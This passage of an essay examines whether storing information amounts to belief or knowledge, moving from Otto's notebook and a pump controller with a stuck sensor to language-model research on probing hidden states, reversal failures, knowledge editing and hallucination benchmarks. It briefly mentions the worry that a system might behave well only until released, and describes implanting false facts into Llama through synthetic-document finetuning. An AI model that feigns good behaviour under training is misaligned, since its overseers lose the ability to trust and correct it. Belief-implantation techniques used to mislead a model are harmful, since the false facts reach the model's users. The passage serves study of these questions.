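Premise 2 also depends on how the system retrieves what it stores. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers described Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he learns in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address in the notebook and goes to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is normal, recalls the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that if Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, Otto believed it before he opened the notebook.

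They did not mean that people believe everything in the books they own. Otto's notebook has four features that make it resemble a memory:

- He rarely acts without consulting it when its contents are relevant.
- He can get the information without difficulty.
- He accepts what he reads there automatically.
- He consciously accepted the information at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

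Clark and Chalmers were less sure that the last was necessary.

The pump controller's database meets the first three conditions if the valve routine consults it before every action, finds q within a few steps and uses q without further checks. It fails the fourth because a sensor wrote the reading and nobody consciously accepted it. We could weaken this condition, for example by requiring the controller to compare each reading with those from other sensors before storing it. But in the Otto example, the beliefs belong to Otto rather than his notebook. The example therefore supports the claim that a database can hold the beliefs of a controller or an engineer who relies on it in the right way, but gives no reason to think that the database itself believes anything.

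The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Searle's man who memorises the rule book is the reverse case of Otto. If Otto can recover an ability by moving information into a notebook, the man should gain any ability the room had by moving its contents into his head. Searle thinks the man gains no understanding of Chinese and infers that the room never had any.

In 1966 Colin Radford argued that someone can know a thing without believing it. In his example, a student insists that he knows no English history and thinks he is guessing, yet he correctly dates the death of Elizabeth I to 1603 and gets several other answers right. It turns out that he once learned these dates. Radford held that the student knew the date all along but was not confident enough to believe it. Keith Lehrer replied in 1968 that a student who does not know that his answer is correct does not know the answer.

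Suppose a similar controller attaches a confidence to each stored sentence and acts only on those above 90%. It has an accurate reading of valve 3, but a cautious setting makes it give q only 40%. A test routine prints the most recent reading, correctly reporting that the valve is shut, while the valve routine ignores q. By Hadley's test, the controller doesn't believe q. If Radford is right, it may still know q, because it has kept the information from a good source and can produce it on request. Saying that it knows q is reasonable if the system's job is to answer questions, but would mislead an engineer who wanted to know whether the relief valve will open.

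### What soundness adds

Premises 3 and 4 require the belief to be true and well founded. A sound procedure answers "Yes" only where φ holds in every state compatible with the agent's information. Whether such a procedure meets both requirements depends on what we count as the agent's information.

If the information is the knowledge base, soundness guarantees only that the controller's conclusions are true if its stored sentences are true. A controller that has stored q while the valve is open will soundly derive r from it, even if the pressure is steady. If the information is instead what the controller's state carries in Rosenschein's sense, a sound "Yes" is true in every run the designer considers. But this standard is as strict as it was for the relay, so a sensor that sticks in one of those runs can make the answer unsound in all of them.

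Soundness also doesn't depend on where an answer comes from. Suppose a programmer tosses a coin to decide how a program will answer "Does 83 divide 8051?", and the result is "Yes". The answer is sound because 83 divides 8051 in every possible state, but few people would say the program knows that it does. Premise 4 excludes the coin toss, but it is hard to say what else it should exclude.

### A stuck sensor and a shut valve

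Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, describes Smith, who has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. Smith has no idea where Brown is, but correctly infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. In fact Jones does not own a Ford and is driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and his evidence justifies it, but he does not know that it is true.

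The same thing can happen at the pumping station. The sensor on valve 3 has worked for ten years, but on Monday night it sticks at "shut". At noon on Tuesday the valve happens to be shut, the sensor reports this, and the controller stores q, derives r and opens the relief valve at the right moment. The controller's belief is true and comes from a sensor with an excellent record, but the controller would have stored q even if the valve had been open. It seems wrong to say that the controller knows the valve is shut.

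On a justification view, a belief is well founded if the believer has good grounds for it. The controller's grounds are the reading and the sensor's record, which are as good on Tuesday as they were on Monday morning. The view therefore implies that the controller knows q on both days, unless we add a condition. One proposal is that the believer must not rely on anything false. Suppose the program stores "sensor 3 is working" and derives q from this and the reading. That premise is false on Tuesday, so the program does not know q then. But a program that copies the reading straight into its store uses no such premise, so the condition does not prevent it from knowing q. Both programs are right by the same luck, so the condition makes knowledge depend on an irrelevant choice by the programmer.

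On a reliability view, a belief is well founded if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs. But it is hard to decide which process to assess. If sensors of this make are right 99.9% of the time, the belief comes from a reliable process even on Tuesday. If we consider only this sensor since it stuck, it is right whenever the valve is shut, so it is 95% accurate if the valve is shut 95% of the time.

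A better test is whether the controller would still have believed q if the valve had been open. It would have if the sensor were stuck, but not if the sensor were working. An engineer can check this by opening the valve and watching the reading. Robert Nozick made a condition like this part of a definition of knowledge in 1981. He accepted the odd result that a controller with a working sensor can know q and derive a simple consequence of q without knowing that consequence. For example, if the valve is shut, it follows that the controller is not being misled by a false "shut" reading from an open valve. But if it were being misled in this way, it would still believe that it was not, so its belief fails the test.

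Linda Zagzebski argued in 1994 that knowledge cannot be defined as true belief plus any condition that a false belief can also satisfy. Suppose the condition is that the sensor passed a self-test within the last hour. The sensor passes at 11:30, sticks at 11:45 and wrongly indicates at noon that the valve is shut. If somebody had closed the valve at 11:59, the system's belief that it is shut would be true and would still satisfy the condition, but it would be true only by luck.

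Williamson (2022), in *Where Did It Come From?*, concludes that we should stop looking for the missing condition. Williamson compares the search to a research programme in decline, in which each definition meets a counterexample and is replaced by a more complicated one. Williamson also calls it a legend that philosophers from Plato to Gettier generally accepted the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. Plato considered this definition but did not endorse it.

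On Williamson's "knowledge-first" view, knowing is a mental state in its own right. Anyone who knows φ also believes φ, but we cannot explain knowing as believing plus other conditions that we can understand without the concept of knowing. The argument from storage to knowledge relies on such an explanation, so on Williamson's view adding more premises of the same kind will not repair it.

Williamson came to this view partly by thinking about discrimination. To discriminate two rods by length is to come to know that their lengths differ. Rational belief is not enough, because someone can rationally believe that two equal rods differ, and nobody can discriminate equal rods by length. In the pumping station, the controller can discriminate a shut valve from an open one when its sensor works but not when the sensor is stuck, so with a stuck sensor it does not know that the valve is shut. The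 controller cannot tell from its own state which of these situations it is in, but Williamson denies that one can always tell whether one knows something.

This gives the right answer about Tuesday, but an engineer couldn't use it to find that answer. To learn whether the controller can discriminate the two positions, the engineer still has to open the valve and watch the reading. Anyone who agrees with Searle will also object that a pump controller has no mental states at all.

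### Asking the machine what it knows

A simpler approach, for a machine that can hold a conversation, is to ask it what it knows. Alexander, in *Short-circuiting the definition of mathematical knowledge for an Artificial General Intelligence*, proposes this for an idealised machine that understands English, obeys commands and never runs out of time or memory. The proposal covers sentences of arithmetic, including those with an added symbol for "I know that". Under this definition, the machine knows such a sentence if it would eventually list the sentence when commanded to list all those it knows.

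This is not circular, though it looks it, because the machine's response depends only on how the machine itself understands "know". Alexander also wants a definition that fits machines with different designs. If scientists studied one machine and defined knowledge as whatever was in its "Memory Bank 35", the definition would be useless for a machine without one.

The machine has to produce a list because yes-or-no questions give bad results. Suppose it answers "Do you know φ?" with "yes" or "no" for every φ, and never answers "yes" for a falsehood. Alexander proves that it must then do at least one of two things:

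- answer "no" for one of Peano's axioms of arithmetic; or
- answer "yes" for ψ and for "if ψ, then φ", but "no" for φ.

If it did neither, it would answer "yes" for every theorem. We could then use it to decide whether any given program eventually stops, which no algorithm can do. A list avoids the problem because the machine never has to report that a sentence will not appear.

The definition does not require the listed sentences to be true, so it describes what the machine takes itself to know. It also depends on the machine being obedient, because the list could not be trusted if the machine had reason to hide what it knew.

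### Flint's search for a physical definition

*The accumulation of knowledge* (Flint, 2021), a series of six posts, starts from the danger that a machine-learning system might come to understand how its developers are training it and behave well only until they release it. Flint therefore wanted to find out what a system knows by examining its internals, without relying on what it tells us. In one example, a robot vacuum cleaner unexpectedly builds a detailed model of human psychology. Its owner might want to switch it off even if it had never used the model.

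The first post, *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, asks us to imagine a sealed shipping container with animals, plants and computers inside. Somebody points to a region of it and says that knowledge is accumulating there. Flint asks what this would mean in terms of physics, without taking "agent" or "computer" as a basic notion. He complains that the philosophical literature nearly always begins with a subject who believes something and asks what else the subject needs for the belief to count as knowledge. The argument from storage to knowledge also begins with a subject who believes something.

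Flint considers four definitions and finds a counterexample to each.

One proposed definition is that knowledge accumulates when a region comes to resemble its surroundings. A paper map of a coast fits this definition, but the same map in a computer's memory does not, because it is stored as a pattern of electrical charges that looks nothing like the coast.

*Knowledge accumulates when a region gains mutual information with its surroundings.* Mutual information measures how much we can learn about the state of one thing from the state of another, however that information is represented. This definition covers the map in the computer, but also almost everything else. Light reflected from the Earth leaves tiny traces on a rock in orbit, so the rock continually gains information about human affairs.

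*Knowledge accumulates when the information is in a digital layer.* A digital layer, in Flint's sense, is a way of grouping physical states, such as into the zeros and ones of computer memory, that lets us predict the next group from the present one without knowing the finer details. This definition of knowledge excludes the traces on the rock. But it would also mean that a camera that records everything it sees gains more knowledge than a person who forgets most of what they see and keeps a useful model of it.

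*Knowledge accumulates when a system's actions become more closely fitted to one particular environment.* In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, Flint explains this with two computer-driven go-karts. One uses a camera to predict the shape of each bend and plans its turn. The other drives straight until it hits a wall and then corrects its course. Suppose that, just as each kart enters a right-hand bend, we replace the bend with a left-hand one. The first kart does worse than if it had been approaching a left-hand bend all along, because it has already planned a right turn, while the second does no worse. Flint takes the drop in performance as a measure of accumulated knowledge. If we add a recorder to the second kart that stores all its sensor data, its performance still doesn't drop, so this definition handles the case that the third definition got wrong.

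In the counterexample to the fourth definition, a ship's crew draws an accurate map of a coast, but the ship sinks before anyone uses the map. No action ever depended on the map, so by this definition the crew accumulated no knowledge. Flint finds this conclusion hard to accept.

The go-kart test also gives a questionable result for the pump controller. Suppose one controller reads the valve sensor every second and another stores the morning's reading and relies on it all day. If we suddenly move each to a station where valve 3 is open, the first adjusts at once and the second makes mistakes. Under the test, the second controller therefore counts as knowing more about the valve, although most engineers would trust the first.

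One reader who replied to Flint, writing as duck_master, defended mutual information and accepted that the rock has knowledge. Another, TAG, objected that knowledge could then never be absent. The answer was that a thing can still lack knowledge of a particular fact if nothing in it depends on that fact. This is consistent, but it doesn't help Flint, who wants a definition that raises concern about the vacuum cleaner but not about every rock.

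The economic model that johnswentworth suggested in a comment on Flint's last definition is more promising. A medieval smith may want to treat iron differently depending on its composition, but if he can't distinguish two kinds, he has to treat both the same way. A note identifying the iron removes this constraint, so we can measure knowledge by the choices it makes available. This measure handles the sunken ship, because the map allowed the crew to steer differently for different coasts, whether or not they survived to do so. It also handles the stuck sensor, which forces the controller to treat an open valve and a shut one alike.

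Defining knowledge by the choices it gives an agent does not yet exclude a rock, since a being that could read every trace on the rock's surface would gain choices from it too. In the discussion of Flint's first post, duck_master proposed that a representation has to be simple enough for an agent to act on it easily. Flint answered that notches on a piece of wood recording the moon's position are very simple, but are not useful in the way a textbook on Newtonian mechanics is. The objection is fair if simplicity means having few marks, but it has less force if we count the steps a reader needs to get from the marks to an answer, as a time limit on belief does. A reader can use the textbook to answer a wide range of questions in a reasonable number of steps, but can get very few answers from the notches.

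Counting steps requires us to say who is reading, which brings back the agent that Flint hoped to do without. Chris Leong and Charlie Steiner both argued that this is unavoidable. Steiner thinks we call the map on the ship knowledge because we expect the world to contain people who can read maps. Flint resisted this, asking whether there is really no objective difference between an ordinary rock and an alien artefact that any intelligent species could decode. There is a difference, but it still involves readers. A great many possible readers could learn from the artefact in a reasonable time, while hardly any could learn the same things from the rock.

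## The definitions applied to language models

A language model is a program that takes a text, divided into short pieces called tokens, and computes how probable each possible next token is. To produce an answer, the surrounding system picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, released in 2024, has about 70 billion weights. The model has no knowledge base that an engineer could read. No single weight stands for "Paris is the capital of France", and the weights that produce this answer also help produce many others.

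The text that a language model is currently processing, called its context, is easier to inspect than its weights. The context contains the instructions, the question and whatever the model has written so far. It is short and readable and lasts for one conversation, while the huge set of weights stays the same from one conversation to the next. An engineer can delete q from the pump controller's knowledge base with one command, but cannot find a fact about Paris by looking through a language model's weights. Researchers have to infer what the weights store from the model's output or from its hidden states, which are the numbers it computes while producing each token.

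### Answers a model ranks first but never writes

If beliefs are stored sentences, we need a test of whether a model's weights store a particular fact. Asking once is not enough, because the answer can change with the wording of the question or the random choice of tokens. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) collects many candidate answers to a question, scores each one, and pairs every correct answer with every incorrect one. It defines the model's knowledge of the fact, K, as the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score.

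The scores can come from the model's output or from its hidden states. One output score is the probability that the model writes the answer. Another is the probability that it writes "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. To get scores from hidden states, Gekhman and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the hidden state for a question and an answer to estimate how likely the answer is to be correct. They trained it on other questions so that it could not learn the tested facts.

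The study tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. For each question, it sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing. The probe ranked the answers better than any output score did for every model and kind of question. Its K was 40% higher on average, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma.

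One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine that is also called B58. Gemma's scores were:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
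| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Gemma never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked it first. In 9% of questions across the whole experiment, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had never produced it. Gemma does better when the question supplies the answer, like the program that could confirm 83 as a divisor of 8051 but could not find it in time. Gemma's probability of "True" for "Volvo Buses" is as high as for any other answer.

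Whether Gemma believes that Volvo Buses makes the B58 depends on the definition of belief. Its hidden states contain information that favours the right answer, which supports saying that it does if belief is information in the machine's state. If belief is what the system can act on, Gemma does not believe it, at least when it has to write the name, because only the researchers' probe uses that information.

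K can be perfect even when the probe would classify its top-ranked answer as incorrect. For example, the probe ranks "Volvo Buses" first but gives it a probability of only 0.465, so it rates the answer as more likely wrong than right.

Reading a fact from hidden states raises another problem for the idea of a store. Such probes detect *linear representations*, which are patterns in the hidden states that a weighted sum can pick out. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that these patterns can change as a conversation proceeds, even though the weights stay the same. A probe's result therefore describes the model in a particular context, and anyone using probes to determine what the weights store has to specify the contexts in which to take the reading.

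### Implanting a false fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, approached storage from the other direction. They gave Llama 3.3 70B false facts and measured how closely these behaved like facts from its original training. The 24 facts ranged from plausible recent events to "gravity follows an inverse cube law". One was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers compared three methods:

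- *Prompting* puts the false fact in the context, along with text written to make it convincing.
- *Mechanistic editing* changes selected weights so that the model completes particular statements differently.
- *Synthetic document finetuning* trains the model further on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treat the fact as true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

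Some tests checked whether the model used the fact without a reminder. For the cake example, the model had to write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Other tests challenged the fact. In one, the instructions told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, a second model argued against the fact over four turns.

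Prompted models used the false facts in their work but often abandoned them when challenged. The edited models did badly on most tests. Models trained on synthetic documents used the false facts and usually kept them under pressure, except for some of the most obviously false claims. They often defended the facts with supporting details from those documents.

The prompted model comes closest to having a classical knowledge base, because the false sentence is in its context, where anyone can read it. The model also passes Hadley's test for a belief base on ordinary tasks, because it uses the sentence as a premise. But it does not rely on the sentence as Otto relies on his notebook, whose contents he accepts automatically. We expect beliefs to be stable, and in this experiment the readable sentences were less stable than the ones spread over the weights.

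Even the trained models were not always consistent. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to find the error in a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law. Fagin and Halpern's logic of local reasoning describes this well, since the model believes the law in the frame of mind it uses to solve problems and rejects it in the one it uses to check texts.

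Slocum and colleagues also trained a probe on the hidden states to separate true from false statements of general knowledge, then applied it to the implanted facts. For both prompting and synthetic documents, the probe usually classified the false fact as true and the real fact as false, though less often for the most obvious falsehoods.

A harder test used the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts, added 20 facts that they had not implanted, and searched for any linear pattern that separated true from false across all 60. They trained each probe on 59 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. When synthetic documents were used to implant the facts, the probes identified most of the false ones but missed the most plausible. The probes missed every false fact about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about earlier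 events.

A pattern that separates implanted facts from ordinary ones does not prove that the model disbelieves the implanted ones. Slocum and colleagues point out that the probe may detect a side effect of the training, and they found that the synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than normal web pages do. The behavioural tests are therefore better evidence of belief than the probes, but they also show that one model can treat the same sentence as true in one task and false in another.

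### Missing consequences

The controller that could only apply its rule forwards never derived the reversed rule. Early experiments on language models found a simpler failure. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" did not learn to answer questions in the reverse order. "B is A" follows from "A is B", and a definition that merely ignored word order would treat the two as the same belief.

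Researchers trained models on statements about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) explains that GPT-4 generated the names and descriptions, and that the researchers paired them at random to avoid conflicts with what the models had already learned. When the researchers gave a model the description and asked it for the name, the right name was no more likely than a random one.

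A model can fail to infer "B is A" from "A is B" when the fact is stored in its weights, but it can usually make the inference when "A is B" is in its context. A definition based only on "what the system stores" doesn't distinguish these cases, because the weights and the context both store facts.

Later work traced part of the problem to the training method. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, which learns to predict the next token, with GLM, which learns to fill in missing passages. On one reversal task, GLM was right about 80% of the time and Llama 0%. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) that the problem persists even with trillions of training tokens, because most facts are rare and many appear in only one order. They propose training the model on each text both forwards and backwards,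 while keeping names and other chosen phrases intact.

Training a model on a fact in both directions improves its answers, but it may do so by storing the fact twice. If so, the model is no better at inference than before, just as adding the reversed rule to the pump controller would not teach it to reverse other rules. Given the film, newer models that reason in writing can instead list directors they have information about and check what each of them made. They can then work out the reversed fact, given enough time, although they do not recall it directly.

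When engineers change one fact in a model, the facts that follow from it should change too. A model edited to place a company in Oslo instead of Madrid, for example, should also place it in Norway. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests for these further changes, and found that prominent editing methods often failed to make them.

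This result places the edited models of 2023 somewhere between the pumping station's rule program, where one correction was enough, and its table of actions, where engineers had to change every affected row. Mechanistic editing still had this weakness in the 2025 experiments by Slocum and colleagues, and researchers were still working on it in June 2026, when *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* appeared.

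Synthetic documents spread a change much further. For example, a model trained on the false law of gravity also changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But the documents were based on a detailed description of a world in which the false fact was true, and that description included some of the fact's implications. The model may therefore have learned some of these implications from the documents instead of inferring them. The experiment shows that the model's answers are consistent across a wide range of topics, but it does not show how much of that consistency comes from inference.

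### The reasoning budget as a time limit

A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it has few steps to work anything out if it must answer at once. Reasoning models first write out intermediate steps, and developers can often limit how many tokens they use. This token budget is the kind of time limit t used in the definition of belief as what is stored or computable within a limit. Asked for a divisor of 8051, a model might have to guess with a budget of zero, but with a few hundred tokens it can find 83.

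A larger reasoning budget considerably increases what a model can do. *GPT-6 Astra (Non-reasoning)*, from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives OpenAI's September 2026 model a score of 45 on a composite index when it answers without written reasoning. The firm's *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gives it 57 at the highest reasoning setting. The model wrote 12 million tokens over the whole test in the first case and 54.3 million in the second. The gap is approximate because the firm has revised the index and the scores may come from different versions. The index also includes tasks such as programming, so not all of the gain comes from answering questions.

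Extra computation can help much less with facts that a model has to recall. Gekhman and colleagues compared a single answer, in which the model always takes the most probable token, with the answer the probe chose from 1,000 samples. Accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. It would have reached 32.0% if the samples had always included the correct answer, but for some questions the model never produced it.

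Slocum and colleagues tested whether more time to think changes a model's beliefs. They implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and varied how much it reasoned in four ways. They asked for up to 30 reasoning steps, asked for increasingly rigorous analysis, told it to think for between five seconds and a full working day, and enforced exact numbers of tokens. In every case they told it to look for contradictions with other things it knew. The amount of reasoning made almost no difference to how often the model gave the implanted answer up to 1,200 tokens, beyond which it mostly repeated itself.

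These results suggest that we can test whether a model "already believed" something before a question by varying the token limit and seeing whether the answer changes. The model gives the same implanted cake temperature at zero tokens and at 1,200, so the answer counts as a belief under any limit in that range, and the arbitrary choice of limit doesn't matter. If the model can answer only after several hundred tokens, as might happen with 8051, whether the answer counts as a belief depends on the limit. What people say about whether 12 and 97 are prime follows the same pattern.

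However, an answer that survives more reasoning may not have been seriously checked. Slocum and colleagues found that models rarely changed an answer they had settled on early in their reasoning. In one transcript, Qwen wrote that 350°F was common advice and still chose 450°F.

A budget of zero also does not isolate what the model stores. Before it writes its first token, the model passes the question through dozens of layers and may combine several facts on the way. An engineer could check whether the pump controller had r in memory or derived it in two steps, but a correct immediate answer from a language model is compatible with both. Audi's distinction between having a belief and being ready to form one may still describe a real difference between models, but we cannot detect it by timing their answers.

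Language models choose tokens at random, so the same model may answer "Yes" in one run and "No" in the next. The definition therefore also has to specify how often the model must give an answer, as well as how quickly. In the Volvo example, Gemma writes "BMW" about 76% of the time. If a belief is whatever the model answers in most runs, Gemma believes that BMW makes the bus, but if we require 95%, it has no belief about the manufacturer.

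Written reasoning can also change what the model believes later. Once a conclusion is in the context, the model can start from it, as the relay controller could reach p10 after it had stored p5. But when a new conversation starts with an empty context, the model has the same beliefs as before it reasoned and must work out the answer again.

### Guessing instead of answering "?"

A sound procedure answers "?" when it cannot establish the answer. Language models often guess instead, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures how often. The test penalises wrong answers but not refusals. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partly correct answers and refusals. A rate of 50% therefore means that half of the responses that were not fully correct were wrong, not that half of all responses were wrong.

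In October 2026 the lowest rate was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, followed by 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. OpenAI's models guessed much more. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. The September and October figures are not directly comparable because the October revision of the test removed questions that had become too easy.

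Knowing more facts and guessing less are separate achievements. The test's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. From this score and either the accuracy or the hallucination rate, we can work out roughly what two of the leading models did in October with every 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
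| Claude Fable 5.1, maximum effort | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% |

Claude Fable 5.1 gave more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but about a quarter of its definite answers were wrong, compared with 7% of Gemini's. An engineer who can check the answers may prefer Claude, while one who has to act on them immediately should prefer Gemini. Neither model is sound, because a sound procedure never gives a wrong answer.

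These are still large improvements. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of the 40 models in the first version of the test, in November 2025, scored above zero. The best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13. Less than a year later, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 on the harder version.

The test checks only whether an answer is true, so it cannot show that a right answer was more than a lucky guess. It also cannot distinguish a wrong guess from a false belief, because it asks a model each question only once. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* specifies this single attempt for each of the 3,000 questions. Repeating the questions would help. A model that names a different record label each time is guessing, while one that always gives 450°F as the temperature for baking cakes has a false belief. We could not expect the second model to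 answer "?".

### Standards for calling it belief

A probe that finds a pattern in the hidden states has not necessarily found a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for a pattern to count as belief-like:

- *Accuracy:* it should mostly track the truth on subjects where the model has good information.
- *Coherence:* its values for related sentences should fit together, so that it does not rate both a sentence and its denial as very probable.
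- *Uniformity:* it should work in the same way across different subjects.
- *Use:* the model should rely on it when it produces its output.

Herrmann and Levinstein draw on experiments in which a single requirement was not enough to identify beliefs. In the Volvo example, the probe is more accurate than Gemma's output, but Gemma does not seem to use the pattern the probe detects when it writes a name. The implanted cake temperature meets the requirement of use much better, because it affects code and cost estimates. The false law of gravity has a problem with coherence, because the model uses it in one task and rejects it in another.

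Deciding how much coherence to require raises the problem of logical omniscience again. If a pattern had to respect every logical consequence to count as belief, no model or person would have beliefs, but if it had to respect none, an arbitrary list of sentences could count. Under a standard like McCarthy's, which requires only that beliefs be mostly consistent and include their obvious consequences, a model could have beliefs despite some cases of the reversal curse, but the standard would need to specify how many such failures are too many.

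Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, wants researchers to explain AI systems the way we already explain people, in terms of attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be cooler. He sets the challenge of "thought logging", building a system that records all of an AI system's relevant attitudes as they change over time, and examines how far probes, written reasoning and other current methods could contribute.

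Anyone who builds such a log must first choose a definition of belief. A log of implicit beliefs would never end, because infinitely many sentences follow from any belief. A log of what the model has written in its reasoning would be finite, but it would omit the cake temperature until the subject came up. A log of everything the model could answer within a budget would include that belief, but someone would have to decide which questions to ask. A probe has the same limitation, since it can only assess the sentences that researchers give it. The contents of the log Chalmers proposes therefore depend heavily on what counts as "relevant", much as a controller's own tests determined which sentences mattered for predicting its valve.

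### Whether a model can know

Researchers have often said that language models know things without defining what they meant by knowledge. Early studies counted a model as knowing a fact if it correctly completed a sentence such as "The capital of France is". Fierro and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, found that this practice often did not match definitions from philosophy. They also asked 100 philosophers and computer scientists which definitions they preferred and whether language models can know anything.

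Completing a sentence correctly shows at most that the model has a true belief. To check whether the belief is well founded, we can treat the training documents as the model's sensor. In ordinary training, a model learns that people bake cakes at 350°F because cookbooks give that temperature. If people baked them at 450°F, cookbooks would give 450°F, and the model would have learned that instead. So its belief passes the same test that the controller's belief about valve 3 did when the sensor was working.

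Synthetic documents are like a stuck sensor, because their content does not depend on the facts. Suppose researchers train a model on invented documents about a recent event, and the event turns out to have happened as described. The model may use the resulting belief and defend it as firmly as any other, but the belief is true only by luck, so it would be wrong to say that the model knows about the event. Even the strictest probes that Slocum and colleagues used failed to detect the most plausible implanted facts. We may therefore be unable to tell such a belief from knowledge by examining the model, and would have to find out where the documents came from.

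*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) raises the more basic worry that a model which predicts words need not have beliefs about what the words describe. It can assign a high probability to "Burundi" as the next word after "The country to the south of Rwanda is" without knowing anything about the geography of Africa, just as a printed encyclopaedia can contain the completed sentence without believing it.

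The fact that a model only predicts tokens does not show that it cannot know anything, just as the fact that a pump controller only switches voltages does not settle whether it has beliefs. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) denies that the earlier paper argued otherwise. Its remark that a model "does not really know anything" applied to a bare language model, which is, strictly speaking, a function from a sequence of tokens to probabilities for the next one. This function does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system, such as a chatbot. Confusingly, people call both the function and the larger system language models.

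The distinction matters because the larger system can do things that the function cannot. A chatbot keeps a record of the conversation, and many can search the web, run programs and read sensors. If connected to the pumping station, such a system could write that valve 3 is shut, read the sensor, find that the valve is open and correct itself, all without any change to the model's weights. If belief requires being able to check a sentence against the world and give it up if it is wrong, the system that includes the sensor is a much better candidate for having beliefs than the model inside it.
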